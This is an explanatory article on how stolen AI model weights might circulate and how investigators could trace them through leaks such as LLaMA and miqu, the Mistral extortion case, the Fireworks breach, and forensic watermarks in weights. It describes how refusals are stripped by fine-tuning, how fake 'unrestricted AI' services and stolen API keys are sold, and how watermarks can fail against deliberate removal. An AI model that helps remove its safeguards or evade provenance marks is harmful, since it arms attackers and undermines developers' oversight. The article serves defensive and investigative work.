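# Stolen AI model weights in circulation: tracing the copies, finding the buyers, and deciding when to intervene

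## What model weights are and what changes when they leak

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. To answer a prompt, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, with the weights as multipliers. The last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until those probabilities become useful. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

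Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models private and sell access over the internet. These are frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time. If someone copied one of the files and the copies began passing between people the authorities could not identify, the developer and the police would have to work out how many copies existed, who had them, and whether to act on the first one they found. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed such a trade in a closed frontier model, so most of the evidence on how to respond comes from smaller leaks and other illicit markets.

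### What the thief gets and what stays behind

The US research organisation RAND singled out weights for protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because they cost so much to produce and so little to use. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens the finished model processes. At that price, $1,000 pays for about 200 million tokens, or some 150 million words. These figures are from 2024, and a thief with a few machines would probably pay more per token than a company that keeps thousands busy, but the gap would remain large even if the figures were well off. Besides hardware, the thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of layers that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief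 might infer it from them.

Stolen weights come without most of the developer's safeguards. The developer of a closed model uses separate programs called classifiers to screen prompts and answers, keeps logs, and bans accounts that break the rules. These safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not in the weights file. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic uses identical weights for Claude Fable 5, which it released generally, and Claude Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation because of its skill at hacking. The difference is that Fable 5 has more blocking. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

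A stolen model keeps some safeguards, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. But a thief can soon remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour by slightly altering its weights. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that once someone has the weights, "there's almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from CBS News, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model altered so that it stops refusing. Someone with a stolen file has the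 same access to the weights as the people who altered those models, so there is little reason to expect a stolen closed model to resist any better.

When a closed model's safeguards lapse, its developer can search the transcripts it has kept, but it would have none from a stolen copy. From May 2025 to April 2026, as ai.rud.is recounts, Anthropic let traffic from its human-feedback contractors run without the classifiers that block biological misuse, across roughly 133 million exchanges. When Anthropic noticed, it searched its transcripts. The search flagged 62 outside its own security tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and has a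 commercial interest in closed models, but if he is right, theft removes most of that protection.

### Publication, leak, exfiltration and distillation

News reports tend to conflate four events that leave the authorities in different positions. The first is deliberate publication, in which the developer puts the weights online. Anyone may then download a copy without doing anything wrong, and, as RAND notes, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

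Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights from the systems that store them, whether by a hacker or an employee. A leak is the spread of weights beyond the people the developer allowed to have them. Either can happen without the other. An intelligence service may exfiltrate a model and keep it to itself for years, and a researcher with permission to hold a copy may leak it by posting it on a forum. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. The distinction matters to investigators because the first evidence of an exfiltration is in the developer's own logs, while the first evidence of a leak by an authorised recipient is in the list of people who received the file.

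Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, without obtaining that model's weights. The culprit sends very large numbers of questions through ordinary-looking accounts and trains a model on the replies. MeriTalk reported that on 8 September 2026 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models this way since at least late 2024. Distillation produces a new, usually weaker model with its own weights, so there is no stolen file to trace. It is still relevant to theft because Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities. ai.rud.is explains that each defence against distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

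### Why nobody can take a copy back

Stolen model weights can be copied, unlike stolen uranium or paintings. They can be in many places at once, the owner can't detect the theft by checking what is left, and police who recover one copy can't assume that the weights are off the market.

Copying model weights costs almost nothing. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes and treats this as an advantage for defenders, because a large file is easier to notice on its way out. Once the file is outside, its size gives defenders little further help. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes and transfers in a little over an hour, though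 the model performs somewhat worse. A seller of weights keeps the file, and each buyer can become another seller.

The owner also still has the original, so an inventory shows nothing missing. A developer learns of the theft from its logs, from a tip, or when a copy surfaces, which may take a long time. The SolarWinds attackers planted hidden entry points in 18,000 organisations through a tampered software update, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Capable intruders can therefore avoid notice for longer than most models stay at the frontier. But SolarWinds was state espionage against ordinary networks, and a frontier developer may watch its weights more closely than those organisations watched their email.

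If police seize a drive containing the weights, they have shown that its owner had a copy, but no search could show that no other copies exist.

A leaked password is as easy to copy as model weights, but its owner can change it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential that lets software use a model over the network), which gave them access to models including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to ai.rud.is, and no weights were involved. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access. A developer can train a better model or stop selling the old one, but the stolen copy will keep working as before.

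### How well developers guard the weights

RAND's study defines five security levels, which have become the usual standard for judging a developer's security. Each level is based on the kind of attacker a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
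| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, with every copy on the network monitored |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that limits copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
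| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable. The specialists it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur had a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most capable state.

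Employees can also leak the weights, and small doubts about each one add up quickly. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two in three chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and the 98 per cent is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement.

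On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters said it could not verify the claim, in a dispatch carried by Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic's own account in August was close to this. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the company designed its protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, placed sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks out of scope, and said that no frontier developer yet met that higher standard. In response to the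 December report, Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Neither company disputed the rating in these replies. The Israeli news site Ynet, in *חשש בארה"ב*, pointed out that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

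The ratings, if roughly right, suggest that the first thief is more likely to be a state service or a well-placed insider than a criminal gang. A state has little reason to sell what it took, so a market among strangers would probably start with an insider, or with a second theft from whoever stole the weights first. This could be wrong, since a single poorly secured server could give a criminal gang access.

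Anthropic has also disclosed that it delayed a training run to protect its weights. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports from Amodei's November essay that the company moved pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to gain time to protect the weights better. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the move. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing reported a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new base model, to guard against theft of weights and intellectual property. The two reports may describe the same delay. Either way, a company in a close commercial race accepted a delay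 of several weeks, which is better evidence of how seriously it takes the threat than a general statement on security would be.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model is dangerous to the extent that it lets its holder do things they couldn't do before. If a model with published weights can do the same things, the theft adds little. The time until such a model matches a given closed one is called the open-weight lag, and it sets a rough limit on how long the theft matters. If the lag is nine months from the closed model's release, a thief who takes the weights three months after release has six months before an equivalent can be downloaded, and one who takes them two months before release has eleven.

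The length of the open-weight lag is hard to determine. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months, which gives some indication of the lag because Chinese companies publish many of their models. But a Chinese company may hold back its best model, which would make the open-weight lag longer than the national gap. Developers elsewhere also publish weights, which could make it shorter.

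How far open-weight models lag behind the top models also varies by task. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, says that K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But it also claims, according to CBS News, that K3 does better than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A commentator on ai.rud.is goes further and considers GLM 5.3, another freely available model, as capable as Mythos 5. Moonshot's claim is about its own product, and the commentator's opinion is not backed by any test. If the commentator were right, stealing Mythos 5 would give hackers hardly anything beyond what they can already download. An investigator would need to know the lag for the particular ability that makes the stolen model dangerous, because a general average could overstate or understate it.

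Luisa Rodriguez raised a related objection in the interview when she asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of frontier models arrives. He agreed that this mattered for competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still be worth years of advantage. He disagreed about misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. This seems right, and it is consistent with the argument from the lag, which compares the stolen model with models that anyone can download, not with newer closed ones. But the lag measures only the extra danger of the theft. When published models catch up, the stolen copy is as harmful as before, and many more people have something like it. Published models might also never catch up. If developers stopped publishing models above some level of capability,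 a stolen model above that level would keep its edge indefinitely.

### Monitoring or disruption

When the authorities find one holder, they can monitor or disrupt. Monitoring means observing holders and sellers without stopping them, to learn who they are and how they are connected. Disruption means any act meant to reduce the number of holders, the spread of copies or their use. The authorities have to choose before they know how many copies exist. They cannot prove that a seized copy was the last one, which favors monitoring, since an early arrest removes one copy and may warn everyone who has another. But copying is easy, so every day of observation may produce new holders whom nobody is watching. The lag strengthens this case for disruption, because it concentrates the extra danger in the first months, when investigators know least about the network.

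## Known leaks and sales, and how the copies spread

How long the police can safely watch one holder depends on how quickly new ones appear, and there is little history to judge that from. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters in October 2026 that few cases of stolen weights are known, although OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of distillation by Chinese companies. Alper was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked them for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity with a stolen advanced model. The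 companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

If Khanna had to ask, there was probably no official count he could look up. The known cases are also likely to be unrepresentative. The public hears of a leak when somebody posts the files, and of a breach when a company has to notify its customers. A developer that lost its weights to a spy service may not know, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The record therefore leans towards publicized leaks of fairly modest models.

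### Models that anyone could download

In an early case, in October 2022, intruders broke into NovelAI, a subscription service for writing and drawing with AI. Its image-generating model then spread as a torrent, a small file that lets a program find the computers holding pieces of a larger file. Everyone who downloads the pieces also shares them, so no central server is needed and shutting off any one computer makes little difference. NovelAI could secure its own systems, but doing so had no effect on the copies already circulating.

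Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models, leaked five months later, probably through someone with authorized access. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta was offering LLaMA on request to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. On 3 March 2023 a torrent appeared on the forum 4chan. This was only a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and the files soon spread to other AI communities.

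*Runaway LLaMA* lists four models in the family, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the whole set comes to about 236 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from 4 March by a hobbyist who had taken one day to finish the download and get the smallest model running. It used about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the best gaming cards of the time had 24.

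A stolen frontier model would probably not reach hobbyists that fast. A model with a trillion weights, shrunk to four bits each, would need at least 21 of those gaming cards to fit in memory, so far fewer people could run it than the many who could store the file. This is only a partial safeguard, because anyone who stores the file can pass it to somebody with better hardware or rent the hardware later.

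A programmer who goes by the name shawwn told The Verge on 6 March, when asked whether he had taken the models from 4chan, that he had downloaded them from Facebook. If his account is right, an investigator who assumed that every copy came from the 4chan torrent would have traced his to the wrong source. Unmarked copies of the same file are identical, so examining them would not have exposed the mistake.

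Meta responded with takedown notices, formal demands that a website remove infringing material. In one dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to act against llama-dl, a repository (project folder) that helped people download the models. Other users had made copies of the repository, known as forks. Because there were more than a hundred forks and Meta alleged that most infringed as much as the original, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

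This was a large result for a single letter, but it came 17 days after the torrent. The removal took down pages that made downloading convenient, but had no effect on the torrent itself or on files already on people's machines. The 403 figure counts copies of a download tool. The number of people who had the weights could have been much higher or, if many forked the tool out of curiosity, lower. Whether the law entitled Meta to the removal depends on whether copyright covers weights.

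Meta otherwise took the leak calmly and said it would not give up its open research, according to Fortune (2023). It had little to lose commercially, since it had been giving LLaMA away to researchers and had no subscriptions that depended on keeping it private. Vincent (2023), in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, found some outsiders worried about misuse and others who thought wider access would make AI safer. In 2023 the worry was mostly about things like phishing emails and personalised spam. We can't infer much from Meta's reaction or that debate about what would happen if a leaked model could find and exploit software flaws by itself.

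In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face without a named developer. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it and that the copy carried a hidden watermark. A developer that gives each customer a differently marked copy can work out whose copy has surfaced. Meta gave identical files to a long list of approved recipients, so it would have had a much harder time identifying a leaker. Watermarks don't stop a leak, because the file is already public by the time anyone has a copy to examine.

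LLaMA and miqu both seem to have been leaked by people who had permission to hold them, which fits the earlier point that strangers are more likely to get weights from a trusted insider than from a spy agency. The number of people allowed to hold a model therefore matters as much as how well it is secured. Frontier developers today share their closed weights with far fewer outsiders than Meta did in 2023, so they are less likely to have a leak like LLaMA's, though an employee could still leak the weights.

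### One buyer, one week

The closest case to a public sale of a developer's secrets involved source code, with no sign of any weights. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP advertised files from Mistral on the dark web. The group had begun by tampering with TanStack, a free collection of tools for building user interfaces that programmers download more than 177 million times a week. Anyone who installed the tampered version also installed malware that collected passwords and access keys. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the files comprised 450 repositories, about five gigabytes in total. TeamPCP described them as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models.

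Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the software kits the company distributes. It said the data was not part of its core code, and that the attackers had not reached its hosted services, user data or research environments. The data is also unlikely to have included a large model, because five gigabytes can hold at most ten billion weights at four bits each, which is small by current standards.

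TeamPCP asked for no more than $25,000 and was willing to negotiate. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week.

These terms make little sense as an ordinary sale. Anyone who only wanted to read Mistral's code could wait a week and get it for free. Exclusivity was worth paying for only to someone whom publication would hurt, and the obvious candidate was Mistral. The offer was therefore close to extortion, with the auction meant to increase the pressure on Mistral. Buyers also had no way to check the promise of exclusivity, since TeamPCP could have kept a copy and sold it again.

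Stolen weights might sell on better terms, because a working frontier model is useful from the first day and some buyers would pay not to wait. But buyers can resell the file and undercut the thief's price. To get around this, the thief can sell quickly to a few buyers at a high price before any of them resells, or keep the file, run the model on rented machines and sell access to it. Customers who buy access never hold a copy of the weights, but the thief needs a lot of hardware and a service that strangers can reach, which gives the police more to find than a single file transfer would.

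TeamPCP asked only $25,000 for what it presented as the internal code of one of Europe's best-known AI developers. In 2024, Hillai Ben-Sasson of the security company Wiz had claimed that confidential models, datasets and code of the kind his team had accessed at AI hosting firms "can go for millions of dollars". One asking price is weak evidence, and the goods may have been worth little. But a low price is what one would expect if buyers can't test the goods properly or trust the seller to sell only once.

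### Weights taken along with everything else

A model that its developer guards well may also sit on a hosting company's machines, alongside the models of thousands of other customers. Ben-Sasson's team at Wiz spent about a year testing such companies. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) explains how the team got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. The researchers uploaded malicious models, escaped the containers (the software partitions that keep customers apart) and reached other customers' data and models. They reported the flaws and the companies fixed them, so no weights went into circulation. The tests showed that a thief could get models from a host without attacking the developer.

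Criminals got into Fireworks AI, another host, in October 2026. Fireworks runs mostly open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read passwords and keys that customers had stored with it. On 23 October attackers broke into an outside cloud company that housed Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own jobs on the machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks noticed and stopped the second intrusion the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attackers still accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

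Fireworks first said it had found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later, on 9 November, it said the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. An investigator who relied on the first statement would have believed for a month that no weights were missing, which is a good reason to treat a victim's early inventory as provisional.

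"Incomplete" weights could be weights saved partway through training, which run but perform worse than the finished model, or a fragment of a weights file, which doesn't run without the rest. 杨's description, unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, sounds more like the first. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so these were probably customers' fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download, in which case a thief gained little beyond the customers' adjustments. Either way, the theft of incomplete weights from a host is weak evidence of what would happen if a complete frontier model were stolen.

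A well-known, financially motivated group had customers' weights within reach at Fireworks but seems to have wanted the access keys. Fireworks linked the attack to LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it, leaving the company with the bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google researchers who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. The researchers also found that some groups broke in while others resold the access. Access is easy to resell, the buyer needs no hardware, and the victim pays for the computing. The thieves might have chosen differently if the weights had been those of a closed frontier model.

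An attacker also used a key that the coding company Cursor had given to Fireworks, and published a malicious extension using credentials found in the exposed data, according to Inc. Russia. Cursor blocked the last of this activity on 1 November. Notion, a maker of workplace software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it kept there. Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, isolated the affected machines and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves. These were sensible steps against another theft, but they could not recover the stolen datasets and unfinished models.

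### Sellers with nothing stolen to sell

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. The trade it found was largely in stolen API keys, methods for getting around a model's refusals, and cheap access to models, rather than the special criminal models that advertisements alone would suggest. One seller offered an automated hacking tool into which the buyer pastes stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, so the seller has no model of its own. A reseller called CloseRouter listed GLM, an open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 from the developer, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. At about a twentieth of the official price, the reseller may not have been paying for its computing, or may have been supplying a cheaper model than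 GLM.

Some sellers certainly pass off freely available models as something more. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and a centre at ITMO University obtained the leaked source code of a service that claimed to offer an AI with its restrictions removed. The service used an open Mistral model instructed to play an unrestricted AI, and it drew its answers from publicly available articles on security. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the advertised port scanning and self-altering viruses did not exist. Vedomosti names the service as WormGPT and the model as Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights and is free to download.

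About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid. Kommersant gives prices of $60 to $700 for offers of this kind. If each paying customer bought once in that range, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000, so a well-advertised service built on a free model might have earned as much as TeamPCP was asking for the contents of 450 stolen repositories. The customer numbers are uncertain. Help Net Security reports that a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed data on about 19,000 users, including their emails and payment details. The two counts may refer to different services under the same name, or to the same service at different times.

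Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told Vedomosti that the main customers are beginners, who pay to avoid the work of defeating a model's safeguards or running it on their own equipment. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the security company Solar, added that some customers do not know that open models exist, and that someone who has bought a tool for cyberattacks is unlikely to ask the police for help getting a refund.

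These customers paid for access to a chatbot. A buyer of a multi-terabyte weights file would probably be harder to fool, but it could still happen. Suppose a seller claims to have a stolen copy of a closed frontier model and invites the buyer to send it questions. The seller can forward them to the real model through an ordinary paid account and pass the answers back. Good answers then show only that the seller has access to the model, which millions of people have. The buyer would have to examine the file itself, but once the seller hands it over, the buyer no longer needs to pay for it.

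Police should therefore be skeptical of an advertisement for stolen frontier weights at first, and should not count the seller as a holder until they have something they can test. Fraud may even slow a real trade, since a buyer who expects to be cheated will offer a genuine thief less. But a real offer would look much like the fake ones, and officers who had read a few dozen fakes might well overlook it.

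### Three ways for copies to circulate

The cases and what is known about state hackers suggest three patterns: the weights are published openly, sold to one or a few buyers, or kept secretly by a state. What outsiders can observe differs greatly among the three.

When weights are published openly, investigators can see almost everything that happens in the first hours. They can find the post, download the file and confirm what it is. They can also join a torrent and record the internet addresses of the computers exchanging pieces at that moment, although an address does not identify a person and many users hide theirs. They cannot see later copying on hard drives and private servers. There is also not much of a network to uncover. The people who downloaded LLaMA did not need to know each other or pay anyone, so arresting one would have led to few others.

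In a limited sale, outsiders see the advertisement, which gives an alias, a price, a description and perhaps a sample and a deadline. The victim may see more, as Mistral did when TeamPCP invited it to bid. The buyer's identity and the number of sales stay hidden. If the advertisement disappears, the seller may have found a buyer, given up, moved to a private channel or never had the weights. Yet patient observation could achieve more here than in any other pattern of spread, because the seller has to communicate with each buyer and take payment. A seller who offers access to the model instead of the file gives investigators still more to examine, because they can query the service themselves.

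No public case exists of a thief silently keeping stolen weights, so this account relies on motives and capabilities. A state that stole a frontier model could use it for its own hacking and research. Selling or publishing it would give rivals the same abilities and alert the developer. The December 2026 reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's security make such a theft plausible. Intelligence services have the patience to keep a model secret. ProtoThema mentions the concern that some may already be storing encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it years later.

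Watching criminal forums would reveal nothing about a copy of this kind. The evidence would have to come from the developer's logs, a defector or another intelligence service. A sudden improvement in a rival country's models is only weak evidence of theft. Chinese companies could also have caught up through their own research or through distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic already accuse Moonshot and DeepSeek of, and the three explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

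A copy can also move from one pattern to another. Meta's controlled distribution of LLaMA became open publication within about a week, and TeamPCP's offer included a threat to publish openly. An employee of a spy service could sell a copy that the service meant to keep to itself. As open-weight models catch up with a stolen model, its price should fall and its seller has less reason to keep it scarce. According to Kommersant, the Russian researchers estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after five to 13 months.

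Nobody can make a published file exclusive again, so investigators have to learn what they can from the dealings between a seller and a few buyers before the files become public. TeamPCP's deadline would have given them a week.

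## Marking copies before they are stolen

Police who download a leaked model or seize a drive can learn where the copy came from if the developer had already put a forensic watermark in the weights. This is a hidden code that records where or when someone took a copy. The idea comes from films and music. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues describe in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* how a distributor embeds a different mark in each customer's copy.

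The leaked miqu model, which Mistral had supplied to a customer, carried a watermark. A developer that keeps its weights private has no customers' copies to tell apart, but it runs the same model on many servers and can put a different code in each server's copy.

Many researchers call these planted marks fingerprints, which can be confusing. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for the whole field. In the narrower sense, a model fingerprint is a feature that nobody deliberately added to the model, and investigators need such features for unmarked models.

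### Writing the mark and reading it back

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark meant for stolen weights. They begin with a 128-bit payload, which is long enough to record a time and a particular server or data centre, though their experiment used only a timestamp. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible payloads, so a developer will never run out of codes, and an unmarked model is extremely unlikely to produce a valid one by chance.

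The developer next adds check bits, calculated from the payload, because later changes to the weights may flip some of the bits. The check bits let a decoder find and repair a limited number of errors. Brown and colleagues used a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, which adds 64 check bits to a 447-bit message to make 511 bits. The payload fills only 128 of the 447 bits, and zeros fill the rest. More zeros at the end bring the total to 640 bits.

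The developer then spreads all 640 bits over the same set of weights in one layer. A secret key selects these weights and gives each of them a random plus or minus sign for every bit. The developer writes a 1 by nudging every selected weight in the direction of its sign for that bit, and a 0 by nudging each weight the opposite way.

Each nudge is 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of selected weights. Selecting more weights therefore makes the changes smaller. If R is a million, one nudge is 0.6 per cent of σ. The 640 nudges to a given weight have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they move a typical weight by about 15 per cent of σ.

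To read a bit, someone with the key multiplies each selected weight by its sign for that bit and adds up the results. The nudges for the bit then all point the same way and add up to 6σ√R. The original weights are unrelated to the secret signs, so they largely cancel, leaving random noise of about σ√R. The signal is therefore six times the noise, whatever the value of R. A positive total means 1 and a negative total 0. Once all the bits are read, the decoder corrects the errors and returns the payload. This requires the key but not the original weights. To anyone without the key, the marked weights look like any others.

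Brown and colleagues also tried to keep the mark from overlapping with the changes that fine-tuning would make to the weights. They ran a small sample of text through the model, calculated the direction in which training on that text would push the selected weights, and removed the part of the mark that lay along that direction. Marking the layer took about 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, with the weights and sample data already loaded.

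At that speed, a developer could replace the marks often enough to date a theft closely. A timestamp records when the developer wrote the mark, and the thief may have copied the file at any time until the next mark replaced it. Daily marking would therefore narrow the theft to a day, compared with a month for monthly marking. For 10,000 copies, daily marking at 0.1 seconds each would take about 17 minutes of one chip's time. It would take longer for a frontier model, which has larger layers than the model in the experiment, but the time would still be trivial compared with the computing time needed to run the model.

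### How many errors the code can repair

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens (about 900,000 words) of example conversations. They repeated this at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole payload without error.

They present the recovery as a consequence of the low error rate, but the figures don't quite support that. A table in *BCH and Hamming Codes*, from the German university RPTU, shows that 511-bit BCH codes use nine check bits for every error they can repair. The code's 64 check bits can therefore repair about seven errors, or 1.4 per cent of the 511 bits. An error rate of 3 per cent would mean about 15 errors, twice what the code can handle.

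The full recovery is still plausible. Three per cent is an upper limit on the error rate, and the ratio of signal to noise hardly changed during fine-tuning. With a signal six times the noise, only about one bit in a billion should be wrong at the start, so the actual error rate may have stayed well below 1.4 per cent. A decoder could also use the 319 message bits that are always zero. That would leave only 192 bits in doubt, and seven errors among 192 is 3.6 per cent, which is above the three per cent limit.

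A developer could solve this problem by choosing a better code. Han's *BCH Codes* states that a BCH code of this length needs at most nine check bits for each error it can correct. Correcting 42 errors would therefore take no more than 378 check bits, leaving at least 133 bits for the 128-bit payload. The check bits would replace the useless zeros, so the mark would tolerate an error rate of about 8 per cent without getting longer.

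The experiment's limits are a bigger problem than the choice of code. Brown and colleagues marked a single layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. They fine-tuned the model only modestly, and someone adapting a stolen model to a new purpose might do far more. Most importantly, they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Their result shows that ordinary fine-tuning may leave the mark intact, which is useful against a thief who is careless or doesn't know about the mark.

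### Ordinary changes and deliberate attacks

Other researchers have tested their marks against more kinds of change. *EditMark* (2025) reports considerable resilience to fine-tuning, and some to quantisation and pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Its quantisation tests went down to four bits per weight, which is relevant because anyone selling a stolen frontier model has good reason to shrink the file. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) claims better resistance than earlier methods to every type of attack it tested.

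In both cases, the designers tested their own mark. This is normal in the field, but designers tend to try the attacks they anticipated, and a thief may try others.

Reviews of the field seem to disagree about how well marks in the weights survive. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes them as robust and hard to notice so far. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) lists attacks that have defeated several of them. Both could be right, because a mark survives changes that a user makes for convenience much more easily than attacks by an expert who is looking for it. Such experts are probably available to a state service that steals a frontier model but not to a customer's employee who posts a model online.

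Some developers plant a mark through the training data instead of changing the weights directly. They add special examples that make the trained model behave in a way they can detect. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) tested marks of this kind on three families of open-weight models, with effective shares of marked data of 3.3 and 6.6 per cent. At 3.3 per cent, one family lost the detectable mark after long further training and after pruning, and another lost it in some tests. At 6.6 per cent, the mark remained detectable in every combination of model, data and attack. Even at 3.3 per cent, five of six models still showed the mark after distillation. A mark placed directly in the weights could not survive distillation, because the new model has new weights.

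A developer can make this kind of mark harder to remove by making it stronger, but has to plant it during training. That makes the method a poor fit for telling servers apart, because training a frontier model separately for every server would be far too expensive. The direct method takes a fraction of a second per copy because it starts from the finished weights.

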